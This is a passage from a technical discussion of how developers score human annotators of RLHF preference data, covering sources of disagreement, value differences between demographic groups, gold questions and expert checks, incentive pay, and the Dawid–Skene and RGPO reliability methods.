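The two careful annotators are equally good at everything that has a right answer, but the one with minority values ranks below somebody who never read the items. A longer record doesn't help, because it only narrows the estimate around 47.5%. Beta reputation gives the same order, with scores of 0.97 for the other careful annotator, 0.50 for the one who never read the items, and 0.48 for the one with minority values.

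The assumption that the minority annotator never matches the majority on value-laden items is extreme, since people with different values still agree about a great deal. If the minority annotator matched on 40 of the 100, the score would rise to 67.5%, well above the coin-flipper's. But a majority annotator who guessed on three items in ten would still score about 83%, so the system would continue to rank a careless person with common values above a careful one with unusual values.

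The problem also depends on the mix of items. In the extreme case, the minority annotator scores below the coin-flipper once value-laden items exceed about 47% of the total. The problem does not arise in a dataset that contains only code.

There is some evidence that this happens with real annotators. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, searched for datasets that had kept known spammers' labels and found only two that met their criteria. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and earlier quality checks had flagged 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work. The researchers scored everyone with three standard methods that use only the labels, removed the lowest scorers, and compared the remaining labels with those of the genuine annotators.

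The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the survey, they never did better at separating spammers from genuine workers than keeping everybody. On the safety ratings, two of the three methods helped, but the best results came from removing only the lowest 2% to 4% of annotators. Removing more than about 5% moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average.

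Fleisig and colleagues also found that the coin-flipper is not a realistic spammer. Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Somebody who always clicks the most common answer will often match the majority, so a real spammer may score well above 50%.

### Four sources of disagreement

An annotator may disagree with others through carelessness, lack of knowledge, a different reading of the instructions, or different values. A single agreement score doesn't distinguish these causes, although they call for different responses. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, make a similar division for safety ratings. They recommend better training and quality control when people misunderstand the task or do it badly, a clearer policy when its wording is ambiguous, and deliberation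 when values differ.

Carelessness produces labels that the annotators would probably take back. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's dataset. A user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One answer suggested a bed and toys, the other suggested asking the dog, and the annotator chose the second.

Some careless annotators can be spotted without comparing them to the majority. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers' intentions, lists five workers excluded for favouring one option regardless of the question. One of them picked option B 5,540 times in 7,644 answers. Such a count can mislead if B is the right answer most of the time. In preference labelling, the developer can avoid this problem by showing the two answers in random order. An attentive annotator should then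 choose the left-hand one about half the time, whatever their values.

Attentive annotators can also miss errors because they don't know the subject. One example in *Diverging Preferences* is a request for an algorithm that finds a generator of a certain group in number theory. One of the answers names the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for listing prime numbers, but an annotator has to know that to see the mistake. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. An annotator who misses errors in one subject may still be excellent in others, so a separate score for each subject would be fairer than one overall score.

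Raters who read the instructions differently can easily seem to have different values. Oesterling and colleagues studied the same 350 chatbot conversations as Fleisig and colleagues. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted when that person would call a conversation unsafe, and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. The task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some raters marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely.

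Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark. The policy didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough, so it is hard to call these raters wrong. However, the study appears to include the 19 people flagged as spammers, so some of the odd patterns may come from carelessness.

The format of a question can also change which items people dispute. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same annotators judge the same answers in two ways, by rating each answer alone and by choosing between two. Overall agreement was similar, but the items with strong disagreement were mostly different in each format, and the correlation was only 0.2. An operator therefore can't assume that a disputed item is ambiguous in itself.

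Yeh and colleagues offer a rough idea of how common each source is. They ran eight strong reward models on Anthropic's dataset, sorted the pairs by how many of the models agreed with the original label, and had three people relabel 40 pairs from each of four groups. They then looked for the causes of two kinds of trouble:

| Cause | All eight models and the new majority contradict the original label | The three new annotators disagree |
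|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 2% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 37% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 29% |
| Question with a subjective answer | 6% | 28% |
| Both answers harmful, false or irrelevant | 18% | 4% |

These figures rest on only 160 pairs and the researchers' own reading of them, but the contrast is large. When the three annotators disagreed, plain mistakes were almost never the reason, which is a problem for any system that treats disagreement as a sign of carelessness.

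The new annotators could also answer "both are bad", an option that Anthropic's annotators did not have. They used it for pairs such as those where both answers explained how to cheat on an exam. Annotators forced to choose a winner from such a pair will choose more or less at random, so their choice can't be used to judge how careful they are.

### Disagreement between groups

Studies so far have found differences in values between groups, but most are modest, and people within each group disagree widely. If values depended closely on group membership, scoring annotators by agreement would drive out whole groups.

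In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers on gender-related topics. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the size of the gap in points.

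Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A person's group is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular answer.

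In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 of them rated each of 1,000 images for harm. Women tended to give higher harm scores than men (a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference). On the same measure, the largest difference between ethnic groups was 0.57, between Black and White raters, while the difference between the youngest and oldest raters was only 0.503. Overall reliability was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had chosen images on which trained raters disagreed.

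Some narrower groups did share a distinct view. The researchers divided agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 indicates a shared outlook. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest ratio, 1.39, while most other groups were close to 1. Scoring raters by agreement with the majority would probably lower the scores of individual dissenters in every group, and would most affect the few groups whose members dissent together.

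These studies asked people to rate single answers or images. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 15,000 people to choose between answers, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers apiece. Three answers were deliberately written to reflect different values, for example religious, secular or balanced, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary reply. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction.

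The language models varied much less than the people did. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the answers expressed traditional values, or none expressed values centred on security. A religious annotator who must choose between two secular replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" can't express a preference for a religious one. This protects the annotator's reputation score, because there is less to disagree about, but the dataset doesn't record what the annotator wanted. High agreement can therefore mean that the answers were too similar to divide people.

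### Guidelines as a chosen standard

A developer that wants to build a product rather than survey opinion can define a good answer in a written guideline and pay annotators to apply it. The guideline then determines which answer is right. If the guideline requires political answers to present both sides, an annotator who picks a partisan answer over a balanced one has mislabelled the pair, regardless of the merits of the annotator's politics.

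Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role "extension" because the annotators extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. In Coyne's two other roles, annotators provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or they have authority as a representative group with some right to decide how a model behaves.

The annotators' role determines whether filtering makes sense. Under extension, a developer can reasonably test annotators against its own labels and drop those who diverge. When annotators provide evidence about facts, agreement between them is also a sensible test. But if they represent a community's views or have the authority to decide, Coyne advises against both tests, because disagreement is part of what the developer needs to know.

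OpenAI's InstructGPT team said openly, in a passage Coyne quotes, that it was aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Anthropic's 2022 project mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A developer that gives annotators this freedom has no written standard for calling a dissenting label wrong, and it would contradict itself if it removed people for dissenting.

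A clear guideline restores most of the premises behind reputation scoring. There is a right answer, the developer's own verdict can serve as a check, and an annotator who has applied the rule well will probably do so again. Whether honest errors scatter depends on how annotators interpret the rule, which varies.

For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each item with the relevant rule in front of them. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's label 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% for model responses. A language model produced the labels, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes. But a majority vote of the ten matched the label on 82.7% of the model responses. The individual and majority rates would be equal if the annotators had always agreed, so they must have disagreed on some responses despite having the same rule.

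Discussion beforehand may help annotators agree. The six annotators for *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risk, went through the rubric and definitions together before they started. Three of them labelled each item, and all three agreed on 165 of 243, leaving nearly a third on which they split. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.742, well above the 0.33 to 0.44 in the study by Ali and colleagues, but the tasks were so different that going through the rubric together can't explain the whole difference.

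Guidelines also leave gaps. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves unclear whether they should use the company's idea of harm, their own or the community's. The developer can add detail, but Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. Any rule on whether a chatbot may change the subject after a harmful remark has to favour one group of raters over another. And if a rule requires balance, annotators still have to decide which of two balanced answers is better.

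Writing a rule doesn't show that the rule is good, or that the developer should be the one to write it. Coyne thinks developers are entitled to set a model's tone, but would leave politically controversial questions to a representative group of the public. Stray and colleagues' results give developers some grounds for a both-sides rule, because approval was on average less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side. On abortion, though, it was 26% lower among conservatives. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

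A developer that adopts such a rule can fairly mark this person's label as wrong under it, but can't also present the dataset as a record of what people prefer. Coyne warns that developers who present it that way may seem to pass responsibility for a model's behaviour to the annotators while making the real decisions themselves.

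## Checking annotators against experts and known answers

A crowdsensing operator can check the readings from a participant's phone against an official monitoring station, and some systems also use such a station to limit how far a contributor can move the combined result. In preference labelling, the closest equivalent is a trusted judgement about which answer is better. A developer can ask an expert to judge some of the pairs an annotator has labelled, or mix in gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows.

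### Gold questions

Developers can use gold questions as an entry quiz or hide them among the ordinary tasks. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), which describes software that finds logical rules in web data, hid one in each set of questions so that workers had to pay attention throughout. It cites a rule of thumb that 10% to 20% of the questions should be tests. The correct answer was "yes" for some gold questions and "no" for others, which catches people who always click the same button.

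The developer also needs a pass mark. *Benchmarking Soundtrack Recommendation Systems with SRBench* (2013) used one trap question for every five regular ones, each with two possible answers. The researchers rejected workers who had answered at least 100 questions but got fewer than 65% of the traps right. Someone who guesses gets about half the traps right on average, but has a 13% chance of reaching the pass mark with 20 traps and a 0.2% chance with 100.

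For preference data, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, want gold questions that have a clear answer and look like the other questions. They use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer answer A in each unlabelled pair, and the developer takes the pairs whose estimates are furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the most extreme tenth. Experts can then remove bad candidates. Without this check, a careful annotator could fail a gold question by choosing the correct answer, because the reward model may favour a fluent but false one.

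Liu, Cai and colleagues tried this on 90 people from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting both right. Half saw the two gold pairs unchanged, while the other half saw them with an added instruction, such as to select Response 2 to get the bonus.

| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
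|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better, but the evidence is weak. The gap between good and bad annotators was larger on those questions by about 0.3 of a question per person, with 45 people in each half. The instructions also sometimes contradicted the task. One told annotators to pick an answer that explained how to humiliate an ex on social media, when the task was to pick the safer one, so a careful annotator could have failed that test.

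### Screening in published datasets

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined how papers introducing text datasets, up to 2022, described their quality checks. Among the projects with human annotators, 9% reported using gold questions, 18% an entry test and 41% a manual check of the finished labels. Only 13% reported removing annotators whose work was repeatedly poor. The true figures may be higher, since projects don't always report their checks.

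NVIDIA's preference datasets had heavier screening. Wang and colleagues report that applicants for *HelpSteer* (2023) took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. About 200 people did the labelling. The contractor, Scale AI, then had at least two people review every annotation, which came to more than 74,000 reviews for the 37,120 samples in the finished dataset. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, so a reviewer can check the reasoning as well as the choice. Wang and colleagues credit that dataset's high agreement to recruiting strictly, removing under-performing annotators and filtering out outlying labels. Because the project did all of this at once, we can't tell from the agreement figure how much screening the annotators contributed.

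In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT team selected annotators partly by agreement, while Anthropic did not. Anthropic chose its annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and, according to Coyne, banned only a few people for very poor work. The company hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

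The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers isn't enough on its own to tell whether the crowdworkers were careless or the pairs were hard to judge.

### The attention model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a formula that separates these two explanations. In their model, an annotator attends to a share η of the items and flips a coin on the rest. On an item that gets attention, the annotator chooses answer A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers A. An expert chooses A with probability q. How often the two agree depends on

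c = 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½)

If both are certain to choose the same answer, c is 1. If either is equally likely to choose A or B, c is 0, and if they lean in opposite directions, c is negative. With c averaged over all the items,

probability of agreement = (1 + c·η) / 2

If annotators split 73 to 27 on a pair and the expert comes from the same population, c is 4 × 0.23 × 0.23, or 0.21. For an annotator who pays full attention, the formula gives 61% agreement, the same as the Bradley–Terry model gives for a reward gap of 1.

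Anthropic's 63% agreement rate implies that c·η is 0.26. This is equally consistent with crowdworkers who attended to every pair, if c is 0.26, and crowdworkers who guessed at random on half the pairs, if c is 0.52. An agreement rate therefore measures attention only if the developer already knows c, which Liu, Wang and colleagues make a condition of their test.

Even when c is known, the test may need a very large number of checks. At c = 0.2, full attention gives 60% agreement and 80% attention gives 58%. In 100 checks, chance alone typically moves the agreement rate by about 5 percentage points, which swamps a difference of 2. To tell the two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error each way, the number of checks has to be about

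n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

where a and b are the two agreement rates, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. With a = 0.60 and b = 0.58, n is about 6,500. It falls quickly as c rises:

| c | Agreement at full attention | Agreement at 80% attention | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58% | about 6,500 |
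| 0.4 | 70% | 66% | about 1,470 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 74% | about 530 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | about 200 |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 29 |

The last row needs so few checks because a fully attentive annotator never disagrees with the expert when c = 1, so one mismatch is enough to show that an annotator is not fully attentive. An annotator with 80% attention has a 95% chance of at least one mismatch in 29 checks. Good gold questions have a c close to 1, so a few dozen of them can replace thousands of expert checks on ordinary pairs.

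Catching an annotator who flips a coin on every pair is much easier, and takes about 265 checks at c = 0.2 and 13 at c = 0.8. An expert therefore needs fairly few checks to find annotators who never read the answers, but will struggle to find those who skip one pair in five.

### The bound on four real datasets

Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how well any test could possibly do on real preference data. If a test uses n checked items, its two error rates must add up to at least

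½ × exp(−n·D)

where D measures how different the labels of an attentive and a less attentive annotator look. The calculation is generous to the expert, since it allows the test to use the exact share of the population that prefers each answer.

They applied it to four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, reaching a reasonably low error takes at least 100 to 500 checks per annotator. On Skywork, it takes far fewer because most of the pairs have a clear winner.

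The real requirement is probably higher, because the bound is a minimum that actual tests may not achieve. For pairs that split 73 to 27, the bound allows a combined error of 10% after about 310 checks, but the best actual test, which uses an expert who always names the more popular answer, needs about 1,050. The four estimates also depend on preference probabilities, which came from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, human ratings for HelpSteer, and GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback. Any of these sources may be wrong about how evenly people would split.

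Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that expert monitoring is "infeasible". If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, experts would have to judge a few hundred pairs per annotator per week. A company that can afford this could have the experts label the data instead, and would then need a way to check the experts. They propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead and seeing whether their answers match.

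Their argument is convincing for weekly assessments that have to detect small lapses, but less so for assessments over longer periods, because 50 checks a week become 500 in ten weeks, and these can be pooled if the annotator's attention stays about the same. *HelpSteer* also shows that a company will sometimes pay to have every label reviewed. Reviewing a label is probably quicker than judging the pair from scratch, though a reviewer who sees the annotator's choice may be inclined to accept it.

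### Gold questions test only clear cases

In the model, η is the same for every item, but real annotators may notice at a glance that one answer is dangerous and not bother to read two long essays on the causes of a war. They would pass every gold question about safety and guess on the essays. The Prolific experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers also chose the other seven pairs to be clear-cut.

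One reply is that gold questions only have to catch people who aren't trying, and developers can judge skill in other ways. Another is that a question can have a definite answer without being easy, as with the neat program that crashes on an empty list. Developers could also make such pairs automatically by copying a good answer and changing one number in it.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well each annotator could be expected to judge the item, rather than using pass marks. In its tests, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

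Gold questions also can't detect when annotators answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often do this. An annotator may read both answers carefully, have no preference and pick one at random. On ordinary pairs, the attention model can't distinguish this annotator from one who didn't read the answers.

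### Annotators learn to recognise them

If a developer draws 10 gold questions at random from a pool of 50 for each batch of work, an annotator's second batch will contain, on average, two that they have already seen. Annotators who know that ordinary items never repeat can then identify the repeated ones as tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag repeated gold questions when the pool is small, and that large pools are expensive to make by hand. It suggests generating gold questions with software, and also argues for telling workers which questions are gold.

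*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) shows that recognisable questions can make checks on workers unreliable. The researchers gave a diagnostic test to 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies. The answers suggested that some were using the video files' metadata instead of watching the videos, so the researchers made new gold questions in which the metadata didn't match the right answer.

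They then asked people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, to compare original videos with compressed copies. At one light compression setting, viewers should see no difference, so the average score should be about 0:

| Gold questions used to screen people | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.60 |
| Original set | −1.92 |
| New set | −0.09 |

Screening with the original questions gave worse results than no screening, presumably because it let through people who relied on the metadata. Screening with the new questions rejected 38.8% of submissions. People who passed answered 97.5% of a separate set of hidden gold questions correctly, so the problem seems fixable, at least until workers find another cue. Preference pairs can contain such cues too. If the longer answer is always right in the gold questions, annotators can pass by picking the longer one.

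### The expert's taste becomes the standard

Under the attention model, an annotator may have a low agreement rate only because they and the expert like different things. The careful annotator with minority values in the previous section is an extreme case. Compared with an expert who holds the majority view, this annotator has a c of 0.9 on factual items and −1 on value-laden ones. The average c is negative (−0.05), so paying attention lowers this annotator's agreement rate.

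The choice of expert also matters. The two experts in MultiPref agreed on only about half the pairs. A panel is fairer than a single expert but needs more judgements. On pairs that split 73 to 27, a majority vote of three experts cuts the number of checked items from about 5,800 to 2,900, but each item takes three judgements, so the total rises from about 5,800 judgements to 8,700.

A written guideline answers this objection for the cases it covers, because there the developer wants its own standard applied. In other cases, the developer can limit experts to questions of fact. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert labels, fact-checking, and separate labels for style when annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, and calibration tasks and periodic audits when annotators' standards drift. An expert can also check whether an annotator's written justification is accurate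 and relevant, which leaves room for annotators to weigh the same facts differently.

### Paying for attention

A developer can use the results of checks to set annotators' pay as well as to decide whom to remove. Liu, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in which the developer announces a pay rule and the annotator then decides how much attention to give. Extra attention takes effort. The annotator also dislikes risk, so uncertain pay must be higher on average to be as attractive as certain pay. The researchers compare each pay rule with an ideal in which the developer can observe attention directly.

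A linear bonus raises pay in proportion to the agreement rate. Suppose that going from 80% to full attention takes effort that an annotator values at $10. At c = 0.2, this effort raises the agreement rate by only 2 points, so the bonus must be at least $5 per point to make it worthwhile. With 100 checks, luck then typically moves the annotator's pay by about $25. At c = 0.8, the same effort adds 8 points, so a bonus of $1.25 per point is enough, and luck typically moves pay by less than $4.

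The developer has to compensate annotators for this risk, and so earns less than in the ideal case. More checks reduce the risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that under a linear bonus the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/(I·n), where n is the number of checks and

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

is the amount of information each check carries about attention. They also prove that no other pay rule can shrink it at a faster rate. A fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark does worse, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√(I·n·log n). Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under a linear bonus, but only to about 44% under a fixed one. This is because annotators ease off until they are only just safely above the pass mark, which leaves some risk of losing the whole bonus.

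The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. If the developer aims for 90% attention, one check at c = 0.8 carries about as much information as 32 checks at c = 0.2.

These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, so they don't establish that a linear bonus is better when there are only a few checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that a pass mark gives the developer tighter control over how far attention can deviate from the target. The evidence for both pay rules consists of proofs and simulations. Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn the same kind of fixed bonus, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses make people more careful.

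The annotators in the model can choose only how attentive to be. Real annotators could also learn what the expert prefers and choose that, even when they disagree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* warns that annotators may game a target that carries a bonus, at the expense of quality. Learning to predict the expert is close to what the developer is paying for if the expert is applying the developer's guideline, but if the developer wants to know what the annotators themselves prefer, the bonus gives them a reason to hide it.

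## Scoring annotators by how far they agree with one another

Gold questions and expert checks both depend on someone who knows the right answer. When nobody does, a developer can still score annotators by comparing their labels with each other. The right answers and the annotators' reliability are then both unknown, and estimating either one requires the other. Statisticians start with a guess at one, use it to estimate the other, and repeat until both stop changing.

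### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their method for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. It carries over to preference labels if every pair has a latent true label, a correct answer that exists but that nobody observes. Suppose five annotators judge eight pairs:

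| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eli | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| 7 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 8 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

The simplest version gives each annotator a single accuracy and treats A and B as equally likely before any votes. It starts by assuming the majority is right. Ana and Ben match the majority on seven of the eight pairs (87.5%), and the other three match it on six (75%).

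The next step is to reconsider each pair using these accuracies. Someone who is right 87.5% of the time is seven times as likely to give the right label as the wrong one, so each vote from Ana or Ben multiplies the odds of the label they chose by 7. A vote from any of the others multiplies them by 3. On pair 8, B gets 7 × 7 = 49 and A gets 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. B is now the more likely answer, at 64%, although A has more votes.

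The accuracies then have to change too. Each label counts as correct in proportion to its probability, so on pair 8 Ana and Ben earn 0.64 of a correct answer and the others earn 0.36. Repeating the two steps gives:

| Round | Accuracy of Ana and Ben | Accuracy of Cara, Dev and Eli | Probability of B on pair 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 75% | 64% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 63% | 99.99% |
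| Final | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |

This back-and-forth is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, though a bad starting guess can lead to a poor solution.

Eight pairs are too few to show that Ana and Ben never make mistakes. The result also depends on the assumption that annotators err independently. If Ben had copied every answer from Ana, the table would look the same, and the method would reward them both.

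Dawid and Skene's full method replaces the single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each possible true label. For example, an annotator who favors the left-hand answer might be right 95% of the time when that answer is better, but only 50% of the time when the right-hand one is. A vote for the right-hand answer then multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.50/0.05 = 10, while a vote for the left-hand answer multiplies the odds in its favor by only 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. With a single accuracy of 72.5%, either vote would multiply the odds by 2.6.

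It may still seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy. Some algebra shows why it can. If two annotators are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1)) / 2

An annotator with accuracy a has an edge over guessing of 2a − 1. Doubling two annotators' agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their edges, so three annotators give three products, enough to solve for all three edges. If Fay and Gus agree on 66% of pairs, Fay and Hal on 58%, and Gus and Hal on 54%, the products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The square of Fay's edge is then 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08, or 0.64. An edge of 0.8 means an accuracy of 90%, and the same calculation gives 70% for Gus and 60% for Hal.

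But 0.64 has two square roots, so an edge of −0.8 fits just as well, and it would make the three accuracies 10%, 30% and 40%. To rule this out, we have to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance.

### Truth discovery in social sensing

Crowdsensing researchers use almost the same calculation and call it truth discovery. *On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing* (Wang, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) applies it to reports of things like litter along park trails or graffiti on walls. People report litter when they see it and say nothing otherwise, so the two possible "labels" at each location are a report and silence.

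For each participant, the algorithm estimates the probability of a report when there is litter and the probability of a report when there is none. Together these make up a two-label confusion matrix. If d is the share of all locations with litter, the probability that a given location has some is

Z = X·d / (X·d + Y·(1 − d))

where X is the probability of that location's pattern of reports and silences if litter is present, and Y is the probability of the same pattern if it isn't. The algorithm then uses the values of Z to re-estimate d and every participant's two probabilities, and repeats.

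Suppose 10% of locations have litter, and three visitors each report litter at 40% of the littered locations and 2% of the clean ones. Each report multiplies the odds of litter by 20, and each silence multiplies them by 0.61. If two visitors report litter at a location and the third doesn't, the probability of litter is 96%. If only one reports it, the probability is 45%.

In simulations with 2,000 reported conditions, half of them real, Wang and colleagues compared this method with four earlier ones. It had the smallest error in estimating participants' reliability and the fewest false positives, and its advantage was largest with few participants. It settled within about ten rounds. They also assumed that participants don't repeat each other's rumours, which corresponds to Ben not copying Ana. Wang, Kaplan and Abdelzaher's later article, *Maximum Likelihood Analysis of Conflicting Observations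 in Social Sensing*, covers reports that contradict each other, which is closer to the case of annotators who choose opposite answers.

Every simulated participant was right between 50% and 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues justify this range by arguing that nobody has a reason to lie more than half the time, since reversing their answers would then reveal the truth. That is reasonable for litter but much less so for preferences, where an annotator can disagree with the majority most of the time without lying.

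### Annotator quality in pairwise comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method compares people who labelled the same item. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted it to rankings built from pairwise comparisons, by adding annotator quality to the Bradley–Terry model. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, the probability that a particular annotator chooses A is

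η·P + (1 − η)·(1 − P)

where η is how often that annotator agrees with the true preference. At a reward gap of 1, where P is 73%, this gives:

| η | Chance of choosing A | Effect of the annotator's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | Count in full |
| 0.9 | 68% | Count a little less |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.1 | 32% | Count in reverse |
| 0 | 27% | Count in full, in reverse |

An annotator with an η of 0.5 is a spammer, and the formula gives their labels no weight. Chen and colleagues describe an annotator with an η near 0 as malicious or poorly informed, and their vote for B over A raises A's score. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage because the algorithm recovers information from people who are consistently wrong.

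Their fitting procedure starts by treating every annotator as perfect, which they recommend as long as annotators are on average better than spammers. If many annotators may be spammers or malicious, they suggest using a handful of gold questions to set the starting values of η.

Another common way to model quality, described in Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of RLHF, is to multiply the reward gap by a number β for each annotator. An annotator in the β model has trouble mainly with close calls, while one in the η model occasionally clicks the wrong button even on easy pairs. For an annotator who chooses the better answer 68% of the time at a gap of 1, the β model predicts 96% at a gap of 4, while the η model, with η at 0.9, predicts 89%. Liu and colleagues point out that one fixed number is restrictive in either model, since the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt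 and unreliable on others.

Chen and colleagues' model can also score an annotator on a pair that nobody else has labelled. If other people prefer A to B and B to C, a vote for C over A looks suspicious. Most preference datasets rarely allow this, because a typical answer appears in only one pair. Developers can instead collect several labels per pair or use a model that generalises across pairs, and recent work on language models has tried both.

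### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use datasets with several labels per pair and run Dawid and Skene's method before DPO. They call the combination Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Huang and colleagues credit Dawid and Skene for the method, but there is weak evidence of a link to social sensing, since Zong is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where three of the four researchers behind the 2012 truth-discovery method worked.

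RGPO allows three labels: A, B and tie. Each annotator has a confusion matrix with three rows and three columns, where C(t, y) is the probability of giving label y when the true label is t. The probability that the true label of a pair is t is proportional to

π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

with one factor for each annotator who labelled the pair, and π(t) the overall share of pairs whose true label is t. EM estimates all of these numbers together. An annotator's reliability score q is then the average of the three diagonal entries C(A, A), C(tie, tie) and C(B, B), so a perfect annotator scores 1 and somebody who guesses scores 0.33.

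If the most likely true label is A or B, RGPO treats that answer as the chosen one. If the label is a tie, RGPO drops the pair, because DPO requires a preferred answer.

Each remaining pair gets a weight based on how strongly the reliable annotators agree. Leaving out tie votes, RGPO adds up the scores q of the annotators who chose each answer and divides by the total, which gives shares P and 1 − P. It then calculates the entropy H, a measure of how evenly the shares are split:

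H = −P·log₂P − (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P)

H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The weight is

w = ½ · (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

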